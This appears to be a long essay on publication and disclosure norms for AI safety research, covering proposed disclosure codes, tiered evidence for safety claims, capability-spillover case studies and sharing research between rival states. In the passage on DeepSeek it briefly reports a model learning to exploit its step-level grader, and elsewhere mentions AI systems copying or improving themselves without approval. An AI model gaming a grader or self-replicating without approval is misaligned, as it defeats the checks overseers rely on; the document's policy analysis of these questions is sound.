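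Private circulation has practical problems too. A commenter who favoured it could suggest nothing better than keeping work within a single research group, and had no good answer for people working alone. Private circulation also leaves outsiders unable to judge the work, just as MIRI's donors were.

### Recording what researchers withhold

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) was an early attempt to spread responsibility for these decisions across the field. Under its six recommendations, researchers would report more about their work and its possible consequences, and treat discussion of those consequences as normal. Research leaders would review consequences earlier and commend staff who identify bad ones. Conferences and journals would consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate review based on risk.

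Navaie's Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment (ECAISA), published in July 2026, concentrates on ensuring that any secrecy is recorded. It sets out eight duties for safety researchers, starting with openness. Researchers who don't release their work in full may use only the other three levels of the disclosure ladder: redaction, controlled access or delayed release. Navaie compares this with the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. Safety researchers would likewise publish the evidence for a safety claim but withhold material that might help someone do harm.

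A committee decides on each restriction. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unaffiliated with the study, and an outside expert on the subject. A lab can substitute its own safety team for the outside expert if the knowledge is proprietary. But it still needs a named outsider if the study claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. If people will use the study's claims to justify releasing a model or making a policy, the lab needs a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review research on human subjects.

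The committee must complete and sign a form covering:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the harm is and how bad it would be;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it enough;
4. which level of the ladder applies;
5. when, or under what conditions, to reconsider.

An incomplete form is a reason to reject the restriction. At Conjecture, by contrast, making a secret project public required everyone's consent.

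Outsiders can then use the public log to contest the restriction, the committee's independence, or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A new committee hears the dispute, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision. The review may still be only partly independent, because a committee of four could include two people defending their own judgement.

The form also covers misuse much better than capability spillover. None of its five parts addresses whether a method would make an ordinary competitor's models more capable. Adding the two measurements from the balance test would help.

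Navaie also lets labs use the ladder to protect commercial secrets, but the form has no place for a commercial reason. The minimum contents of a log entry don't include a reason at all, although other parts of the code call for one. Outsiders already struggle to tell whether frontier labs withhold research because of danger or competition, so the reason may be the most useful thing an entry could contain.

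So far, the evidence for ECAISA comes from a small audit. Navaie used a scoring guide to give eight influential alignment papers 0, 1 or 2 for each duty. A second person scored three of the papers, and 83% of the 24 pairs of scores matched. The weighted kappa was 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement. This statistic corrects for chance matches and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

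The figure measures how consistently two people applied the scoring guide to a very small sample. It doesn't show that reviewers would agree about what to withhold, because nobody in the audit made that decision. It also doesn't show that high-scoring papers are more reliable. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs larger tests, the last of which would compare researchers who follow it with a control group.

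### When nobody may see the evidence

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) start with researchers who publish their conclusions but withhold the evidence. A lab may write that a model is safe enough to release without publishing the prompts, scoring rules or danger threshold it used to decide this. Vishwarupe and colleagues think the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to check.

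In May 2026 they proposed that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require authors to list every such claim, describe exactly what they tested, and assign the evidence to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong conclusions, with qualifications |
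| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

Reviewers could challenge the authors' choice of tier. For controlled evidence, the panel would publish a short statement on how well the evidence supports the claim.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the weakening of claims in the restricted tier "right-scaling". Readers can't tell a careful test from a careless one if they can't inspect either. If readers gave both full credit, a lab with poor evidence would do best to call that evidence too dangerous to share. Right-scaling removes this incentive. The claim may still be true, and the authors may still mention it, but readers have no independent reason to rely on it.

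In a hypothetical example, a lab claims that a model gives only limited help with weapons and shows a confidential panel the 2,400 prompts it used. The panel accepts the claim but publishes three caveats, including that the automated judge disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a sample. The lab also reports results on a public set of prompts, which anyone can check. It says that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation in incidents, but outsiders can't examine those records, so the paper may mention them but can't use them to justify release.

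This disadvantages a lab that has done excellent tests with material too dangerous to show even to a panel. But a policymaker reading the paper can't distinguish that lab from a careless one, and would be unwise to rely on either. The larger gap is that right-scaling affects only claims about safety. It would not cover a paper on a training method with a large spillover if the authors never claimed that a frontier model was safe.

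### Can a log entry give the secret away?

Navaie answers that outsiders can audit a decision without seeing the restricted material if they know that a restriction exists and roughly why. But disclosing even that much can give away an idea hazard. The signatures add to the risk, because the name of a specialist in a narrow field may reveal the subject.

The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 shows that announcing that a secret exists can be worthwhile. It alerted attackers that widely used cryptography had weaknesses, but it also gave organisations a reason to replace vulnerable systems. Under ECAISA, the companies would also have had to give a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

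Publishing counts of exceptions would reveal less than publishing individual entries. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to publish figures on how many claims fall into each tier, and a lab could similarly report how many papers it delayed or withheld, and on what grounds. But nobody could use those totals to contest a particular decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Labs could add some scrutiny by handling their logs the same way, publishing the totals and showing the full entries to such a body.

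### Are there enough independent reviewers?

In 2021, Partnership on AI listed access to qualified reviewers as an unsolved problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people can review frontier safety work and that some of them have ties to the labs. Their proposed rules would shrink the pool further. Academics on the panel could not have received frontier-lab funding in the previous 24 months, and members would have to withdraw from reviewing a paper if they had written with its authors in the previous five years.

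They propose starting with a panel of five to seven people and at most five papers per conference cycle. Each paper would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours in total. National AI safety institutes and independent evaluators would host the reviews according to their expertise. One reviewer could handle material that is confidential but not hazardous. This seems manageable for a trial, but it is little evidence of whether the system could cover a whole field.

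ECAISA would need many more people, because every restriction requires a committee. If somebody contests a three-person committee's decision, a second committee of three needs at least two new members, so one contested paper occupies at least five reviewers. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on teams that try to refute prominent claims. Over time, this might train more reviewers, although independence alone won't make them good at predicting how others will use a result.

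### Why would a lab join first?

A lab that adopts ECAISA alone pays for reviews and paperwork while its competitors don't. Navaie calls this a coordination failure and would change the incentives from outside. Conferences could require compliance for acceptance, regulators or government buyers could demand it, and funders could pay for verification. Labs may also fear that a signed record of dangerous findings would help someone sue them. Participants in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to those who disclose risks.

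Vishwarupe and colleagues expect the prestige of peer review to attract labs. They also think readers can learn something about a claim if the lab refuses to show its evidence even to a confidential panel. But labs don't always need a conference. Anthropic published its cryptography results itself and found its own expert readers. Conferences also review only submitted papers, so they can't demand a log entry for one that a lab has withheld completely, though a regulator could if it had the legal power.

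Computer security offers some encouragement. Hall and colleagues write that companies often used to respond to reports of flaws with legal threats, and that many now pay for such reports. They add that growing openness does not seem to have crippled the industry. But a software company benefits from learning of a flaw because it can then repair its product. A lab gets no comparable benefit from publishing its reasons for withholding a capability advance, so it will probably need more outside pressure.

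### What anyone has adopted

No lab, funder or conference is known to have adopted ECAISA or the three-tier proposal as a whole, but some of their components are already in use. NeurIPS introduced a statement on broader impacts in 2020 and a checklist covering societal impact in 2021, both before Partnership on AI published its recommendations. NeurIPS also has an ethics review, which resembles the separate process that Partnership on AI wanted. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, awards badges for research materials that reviewers have examined, even if the authors keep those materials private.

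The frontier lab Anthropic has adopted something close to the controlled tier, but only for its risk reports, not its research papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that it promises to publish the risk reports with as few redactions as possible and gives external reviewers private versions.

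## Would these screens have caught the spillovers already known?

Three pieces of safety research come up repeatedly in arguments about capability spillover: training AI systems on human feedback, explaining how language models pick up patterns from their prompts, and rewarding each step of a model's reasoning. In each case it matters whether the capability gain would have happened anyway, because withholding a paper achieves little if someone else is about to publish the same result.

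### Learning from human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to teach an AI system goals that people can recognise but can't easily program. A person watched pairs of short clips of the system and picked the better one. A separate network learned to predict these choices, and the system learned to behave in ways that network rated highly. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do a backflip.

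The researchers hoped this would let powerful systems serve complex human values instead of crude goals that are easy to program. Their results gave little sign of a large gain in general capabilities. The method nearly matched training on a programmed reward in tests on simulated robots, but it did worse on several Atari games.

The gain came five years later, with language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, that November.

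Two months later, Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but said that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. He thought the method mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems.

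A reader of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success, because they saw human feedback as roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. They guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and gave human feedback most of the credit. The claim about GPT-3 is too strong, because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a free website that anyone could use. But the reader was surely right that a method can matter enormously to a company without raising its benchmark scores much.

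A commenter on Christiano's post argued that others would have developed the method anyway. John Schulman's team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, and Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, so the team would probably have arrived at this method or something equally good. The commenter also noted that most follow-up work on human feedback did not do very well with GPT-3. If so, safety researchers could have started later and lost little.

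The two disagreements have to be considered together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human feedback accounted for half of a $10 billion boost in investment, and that other researchers would have had the method ready a year later. The early safety work then brought $5 billion of investment forward by a year, which is a much smaller effect than creating $5 billion of investment. Human feedback probably contributed a good deal to ChatGPT, but nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how much sooner it arrived because of safety researchers.

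### Induction heads and H3

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, started the worry about interpretability that helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's guidance. An induction head is a small part of a language model that finds the previous appearance of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, though their evidence was much stronger for small models than for large ones.

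"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was part of an effort to make models understandable enough to check for safety, not to design better ones. It reported that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, and treated this as relevant to safety because a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly.

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues published *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), which introduced H3. They worked on state space models, an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation for long texts but had performed worse on language. To find out why, they tested existing designs on two toy tasks: doing what an induction head does, and associative recall, which requires remembering which item went with which. These designs did poorly, so the researchers built H3 to handle both tasks. A hybrid of H3 and two transformer-style layers predicted text slightly better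 than a comparable transformer, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster.

The link is unusually easy to trace because the designers took one of their toy tasks from the safety paper. It is harder to say how much they needed it, since they were already improving state space models, and associative recall, a task from older machine learning research, exposed much the same weakness. The induction heads paper probably saved them some time. H3 then influenced Mamba, a better-known design from late 2023, but transformers still dominate, so the total effect on capabilities looks modest so far.

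### Rewarding each step of reasoning

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., OpenAI, 2023) compares two ways to train a model to grade solutions to competition mathematics problems. Outcome supervision trains the grader only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on people's marks for each step. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each grader picked the solution it rated highest. The grader trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the grader trained on outcomes.

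"Let's Verify Step by Step" describes process supervision as likely to be safer than grading outcomes, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, whereas a model graded on outcomes can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. The paper also presents the capability gain as good news. Safety methods often reduce performance, and this "alignment tax" discourages developers from using them. Process supervision improved performance, at least in mathematics, and the researchers hoped this would lead more developers to adopt it. They released 800,000 of their labels for individual reasoning steps.

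OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. It works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it shares some contributors with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. OpenAI did not disclose enough about the training for outsiders to tell whether it rewarded individual steps. The best evidence against a strong link between the paper and reasoning models comes from DeepSeek, whose January 2025 account of R1 described training that mainly rewarded correct final answers. DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps but listed this among its failures, because it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the grader.

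Step-by-step supervision improved mathematical performance in 2023, but competitive reasoning models did not depend on it. Google DeepMind had published its own comparison of process and outcome supervision in November 2022, so the idea would have been public even if OpenAI had not published.

### A possible new case

No spillover from 2025 or 2026 is as well documented as these, but readers have worried that one benchmark could cause one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models can judge proposals for safety research. They built the benchmark because people may need AI to do much of this research if capabilities advance too fast for human researchers to keep up.

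One reader objected that *TASTE* was almost the same as a benchmark for research judgement in general, which Anthropic could then train its models to do well on. One of the researchers replied that skill at judging safety proposals might not transfer to other research, since models would probably be much stronger by now if such transfer were easy. The researcher conceded that transfer might become easier, and that capabilities research also has many questions that only human judgement can settle, but on balance expected safety researchers to use the work much more than capabilities researchers would.

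Researchers must ask for access to the TASTE data, which resembles the controlled access on Navaie's ladder. But the researcher thought most of the immediate impact would come from the method for collecting reliable judgements, which the published paper describes. If the worry about spillover is right, the restriction protects the data but leaves the more important method public.

### The three cases and the four screens

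None of the four screens existed in 2017, and publication by default with recorded exceptions first appeared as a full proposal in 2026. The table therefore applies each screen's rules to what people knew on the day of publication. The internal review column records what happened, and the other columns are judgements.

| Research | Balance test | Internal review | Nondisclosure by default | Publication by default |
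|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, 2017 | Passes on the scores | Released | Secret under Conjecture's rules; unclear under MIRI's | Released |
| Induction heads, 2022 | Nothing to measure | Released | Probably private | Released |
| Step-by-step supervision, 2023 | Fails the strict version | Released | Probably private | Released |

The balance test would have clearly flagged only step-by-step supervision. The paper reported a gain of almost six points in mathematical accuracy, which is a capability score, and had no separate measurement of safety to weigh against it. Step-by-step supervision also seems to have mattered least to what followed. Human feedback, which probably mattered most, would have passed in 2017, because the robots and Atari players trained with it did no better than usual. A thoughtful author filling in the X-Risk Sheet might have noticed that the method could help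 models follow instructions, which the sheet lists as a general goal. Even in 2022, standard benchmarks would have missed most of the effect, since people found the model more useful but Ouyang and colleagues measured small losses on some benchmarks.

All three papers passed whatever checks OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had in place. Even after OpenAI became secretive about its products, it still published a method for improving them, releasing its step labels only two months after withholding almost everything about how it trained GPT-4. DeepMind's later six-month wait for "strategic" papers might have caught human feedback or step-by-step supervision. Six months would hardly have mattered for human feedback, which took five years to reach a popular product, but it could have taken up most of the nine months between the induction heads paper and H3.

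Conjecture's rules would have caught the most, because all three projects could conceivably have advanced capabilities. MIRI's rule is harder to apply to human feedback. MIRI released work when it expected a specific safety benefit, and Christiano and his co-authors could have named one. The induction heads work had a more general safety benefit, and its insight was fundamental, the kind that Hobbhahn and Chan later called riskiest.

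Keeping any of this work private would have had drawbacks for safety. Developers use human feedback to teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers outside the labs could not have studied the method's weaknesses without knowing how it worked. One could argue that companies needed the method for their products and would have developed it themselves, leaving safety researchers free to work on problems it doesn't solve. That might have been a better use of their time, but companies would then have decided how to use the method with less advice from people who had thought about its failures. Withholding the work on induction heads would probably have slowed interpretability research, because later researchers used these heads as a standard example of a mechanism they could find and test. Withholding the step labels would have deprived outsiders of a large dataset but perhaps not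 of the idea.

Publication by default would have released everything, because Navaie's form covers misuse but not spillover.

Nondisclosure by default catches the cases in the table because it withholds nearly everything, so the table doesn't show that it is good at spotting spillover. These cases are also famous because something followed from them, and a fair test would include safety papers that had no such effect. Suppose 10 papers in 1,000 cause serious spillover, and a more selective screen catches 8 of them but also stops a fifth of the harmless ones. It then stops 8 + 198 = 206 papers, of which only about 4% are dangerous. These rates are invented, but as long as serious spillover is rare, even a fairly accurate screen will stop more harmless papers than dangerous ones.

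### How well can experts judge safety research?

A screen can do better than this only if someone can tell promising papers from dangerous ones. TASTE tests whether people and models can recognise good safety research, which provides some evidence on half of that task.

An AI model wrote 135 research proposals to answer 45 questions. Baig and colleagues then recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

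To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had read both proposals. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the expert labels 60% of the time.

Even 60% is only slightly better than guessing. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models in the benchmark had guessed, there would have been roughly a 40% chance that at least one would reach 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which suggests some skill. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

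The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not. When a reader of *TASTE* pointed this out, one of the researchers accepted that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

The human results are more worrying for anyone designing a screen. The experts agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons before discussion, barely more than chance, and on 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about, which were 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion. The 77% figure comes from an even more selective set. A review board exists largely to decide the less clear cases, on which these experts did not reliably agree.

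The reviewers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and a board that spent days on a paper would presumably do better. But Baig and colleagues asked them to score only research merit, meaning the importance of the problem, the approach and the overall quality, and not hazard. A reviewer who can recognise an excellent proposal may still fail to see what a competitor could build from it. The close agreement between the two people who applied Navaie's scoring guide doesn't show that reviewers can judge hazard either, because they were checking what papers had disclosed.

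AI models do much better when an experiment can show them whether they are right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments, a separate AI agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much.

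A lab could make the balance test more useful by having an AI model spend a few days trying to improve capabilities with a method before the lab releases it. Such a trial might have shown a gain from step-by-step supervision, but a trial in 2017 would not have shown the gain from human feedback, because the language models that later benefited from it did not yet exist.

### Does recognising a danger lead authors to withhold?

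Authors who see a danger may publish anyway. The table divides the 54 hacking papers from *Recognition Without Mitigation* by whether their authors acknowledged dual use.

| Did the authors acknowledge dual use? | Papers | Released code or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31 | 19 (61%) |
| No | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The audit is evidence against the hope that authors who recognise a danger will usually hold something back. It doesn't show that recognising a danger makes people less careful, because with so few papers, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten even if acknowledgement and release were unrelated.

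Researchers may have released their tools to help defenders. Of the papers that acknowledged dual use, 52% gave defenders at least some general advice, compared with 9% of the others. But 77% reported no concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access or explaining how to defend against AI attackers in particular. Of the 27 papers that released neither code nor prompts, only four gave security as the reason or offered restricted access.

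The audit's lesson for the X-Risk Sheet and conference checklists is that asking authors to describe a danger only gets them to describe it. If the designers of these forms want authors to withhold anything, they have to ask what authors withheld and why.

### One mistaken release is enough

So far, each screen has judged one group's paper. When several groups hold the same result, each can release it without the others' consent, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It can happen even when every group is careful and well-meaning, because any of them can make an honest mistake.

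Suppose that ten groups discover the same dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten hold it back is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%.

If each group's chance of error were 20%, the figure would be 89%.

The dangerous result would be much less likely to get out if several of the ten groups had to judge it safe before any of them could release it. The table shows how often it would still get out under this rule.

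| Groups that must judge it safe | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

Requiring at least three of the ten groups to approve a result would keep few harmless results private if the groups are equally good at recognising them. When each group has a 90% chance of correctly approving a harmless result, at least three will almost certainly approve it. Requiring all ten to approve, much as Conjecture requires every project member to consent, would be too strict because most harmless results would stay private.

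AI researchers read the same papers and move between the same companies, so different groups are likely to overlook the same dangers. That makes a release by at least one group less likely than the 65% expected if their mistakes were independent, but it also makes a second opinion less valuable. If all ten groups always made the same mistake, the dangerous result would get out 10% of the time, however many of them had to agree to release it.

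Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each group should defer to some extent to what the others would decide, by talking to them, accepting a vote, or at least asking why nobody else has released the result. But the others may have judged the result dangerous, or they may never have found it. To learn which, a lab would have to tell its competitors enough about the result for them to recognise it, and if the result is an idea hazard, that may be enough to give it away.

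## What changes when research is shared with a rival state?

Publishing a paper shares it with every rival state. Chinese and American researchers can read each other's safety papers on the day they come out. A government can keep a method from its rival only by also keeping it from its own universities and allies. A separate rule for sharing with rivals therefore matters only for research that is unpublished, delayed, or produced jointly by the two sides.

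Some research judged too dangerous or too valuable to publish could still be shared with a rival state. Shevlane and Dafoe's model implies that criminals may gain more from such a result than a capable state agency would. If criminals are the main danger, two governments could exchange the result fairly safely, provided that both kept it secret. Sharing may also be warranted when a lab postpones a paper on a weakness until developers have fixed it, because foreign developers whose models have the same weakness need to hear about it before publication.

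Joint research is different because people learn from each other even if they never publish a paper. They see unfinished work, ask questions and may use each other's computers. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they pursue them together. Coordination can rely on public knowledge, but collaboration almost always involves something unpublished. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated when they signed a statement on AI in Seoul. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated when they tested an OpenAI model together.

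American and Chinese academics already collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Universities may have to check a partner's military links, consult sanctions and export control lists, and consider how others could misuse the results. Bucknall and colleagues found that few of these checks address the distinctive features of a given technology. Governments reveal little about how they assess their own cooperation with rivals.

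### The frontier and the lead

A result can be harmless to the world and still unwelcome to the state that is ahead. Suppose that we could score each state's best AI system on a single scale. The world's frontier is the higher of the two scores, and the lead is the difference between them:

frontier = max(leader, follower)

lead = leader − follower

The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the states share | Leader | Follower | Frontier | Lead |
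|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| A method the leader already uses | 100 | 96 | 100 | 4 |
| A method new to both | 110 | 100 | 110 | 10 |
| A safeguard with no effect on capability | 100 | 90 | 100 | 10 |

Sharing the method that the leader already uses doesn't make the world's most powerful system any more powerful, but it cuts the leader's lead by more than half. This is a differential advance, a gain that helps one state more than its rival. Sharing the method that is new to both states does make the most powerful system more powerful, which a researcher worried about capability spillover would most want to avoid. But it leaves the lead intact, so a government that cared only about staying ahead would have no reason to object, unless it wanted to keep the whole gain for itself.

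A shared method is unlikely to help both states equally. A method that needs enormous computing power would help the state with more chips, while one that saves computing power might help the state with fewer. Sharing a paper could therefore widen or narrow one state's lead over the other, depending on what each lacks.

American officials have openly said they want to protect the US lead in AI. In May 2026, when the US and Chinese governments discussed AI at a summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead (*US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder, 2026). A month later he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). Even some advocates of slowing down share this fear. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and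 Kok, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown but warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world".

China, as the follower, has the opposite worry. It says it takes AI safety seriously, but Lim and Kok note that it objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. A shared safety rule that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that was its purpose.

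Rival states may still have reason to share research because an accident or attack can harm countries other than the one that built the system. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the Beijing summit that people could misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. If so, the leading state benefits when its rival's systems become safer, and it ought to look for research to share that makes them safer without making them much more capable.

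### Permissive action links

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues take this example from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. They say the sharing was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

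The United States benefited if the Soviet Union used the locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. It therefore did not need any Soviet technology in return. The locks also did not make warheads more powerful or missiles more accurate, so they resemble the safeguard in the last row of the table.

Most AI safety methods are harder to separate from the system they protect, as human feedback was. A method may also depend on details of how a lab trains its models, which the lab would have to explain before anyone else could use it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share techniques that reliably make an AI system less likely to copy or improve itself without human approval. They add that sharing must reduce global risk and must not reveal sensitive commercial or security information. Early permissive action links met both conditions, but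 it's harder to think of an AI technique that clearly does.

Even a perfect lock on a weapon could have a drawback, because a government that trusts its locks may feel able to keep more weapons ready to fire. Bucknall and colleagues recognise a similar effect in AI, where a safety advance may make a system more suitable for deployment. A leader deciding whether to share such an advance should therefore consider whether the rival would use powerful systems more widely, as well as whether those systems would become more capable.

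### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues assess cooperation against four risks. It could advance the global frontier, improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opening to do deliberate harm. Anyone who screens a paper for publication already has reason to worry about the frontier and about sensitive information. A rival's relative gain matters only if the decision-maker cares who benefits. Deliberate harm is largely a risk of working together, since a partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared equipment, while publishing a paper doesn't give readers access to the author's computers.

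They apply these risks to four areas where cooperation is under way or has prominent supporters:

- Verification means checking claims about an AI system or the resources behind it, such as how much computing power a training run used.
- Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as rules for reporting accidents.
- Infrastructure means the hardware and software that safety researchers work with.
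- Evaluations are tests of what AI systems can do and how safely they behave.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival differentially | Exposes sensitive information | Opens the way to deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
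| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues favour verification and protocols. Verification suits sharing between rivals because it confirms or refutes a claim already made. Checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset reveals much less than finding out what data it used, which could expose valuable secrets. The two sides can also agree in advance on which claims to check. The Open Skies Treaty worked this way. Its members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply its own.

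Verification research still carries some risk. Designing a check that works inside a chip may require detailed knowledge of the chip, although some proposals avoid this. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count processors will also see its security measures. A rival that helps to build a verification system could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. Publication would then make cooperation safer, because outsiders could check each side's work.

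Protocols score lowest on every risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Developers in both countries have signed voluntary safety commitments, which officials could compare without asking for secrets. Governments could also agree on what counts as an AI incident, or set common standards for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while keeping their own security arrangements private. Countries already do this with cryptography, agreeing on international standards and building their own secure versions.

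Deliberate harm is still possible, but it takes the form of political manoeuvring. States and companies sometimes push for international standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese use of telecommunications standards against foreign companies, though they consider such misuse the exception.

Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster that runs large safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. But sharing a cluster also makes it easier to notice what a partner is doing, which lowers the chance that the partner secretly gains a large advantage. Some software is much less sensitive. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which are tools for testing models, probably reveal little about either country's other infrastructure.

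Sharing evaluations can be risky, even though a test measures a model without changing it. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do must draw out its full abilities, and their techniques can also be useful in ordinary products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The technique is valuable to testers, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to create that ability track their progress. Tests of weapons knowledge or hacking may require sensitive expertise, whereas tests for false or biased answers usually don't.

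### How far to trust the ratings

These ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers, who call them preliminary. The researchers did not measure how much any shared result had helped a rival, or study the benefits in each area. They don't claim that their four risks are the only ones or that they have found the best areas for cooperation. They add that states need not avoid infrastructure and evaluations just because these are harder.

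Risk can vary more within a research area than between areas. Evaluations as a whole look riskier to share than verification, but a test for biased answers would reveal less than a chip-level verification system that required knowledge of the chip's design. An official deciding whether to approve a specific project would do better to assess it against the four risks than to rely on the rating for its area.

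Protocols are also safe partly because little new research passes between the states. This makes them a good place to start, but a less useful guide to harder decisions, such as whether to share an unpublished method for making models honest. The four areas do not include training methods or interpretability, although worries about capability spillover often concern this kind of work.

None of the 22 researchers listed a Chinese institution as their employer. Chinese officials might rate the same areas differently, particularly verification, which could mean letting foreign inspectors into their data centres. Both governments would have to accept the ratings before using them to decide what to share.

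### A minimal competitive edge

Researchers from both countries helped write the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference that April attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. It describes "areas of mutual interest", where developers would benefit from sharing information widely. It argues that some safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge while serving a common interest", much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing to sell aircraft. No country or company gains from an AI accident, because it would harm everyone.

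This is close to a criterion for sharing, under which a state may pass on a result that improves safety and gives the recipient little competitive advantage. The text mentions verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as promising areas, citing Bucknall and colleagues, although they consider evaluations more difficult than the other two.

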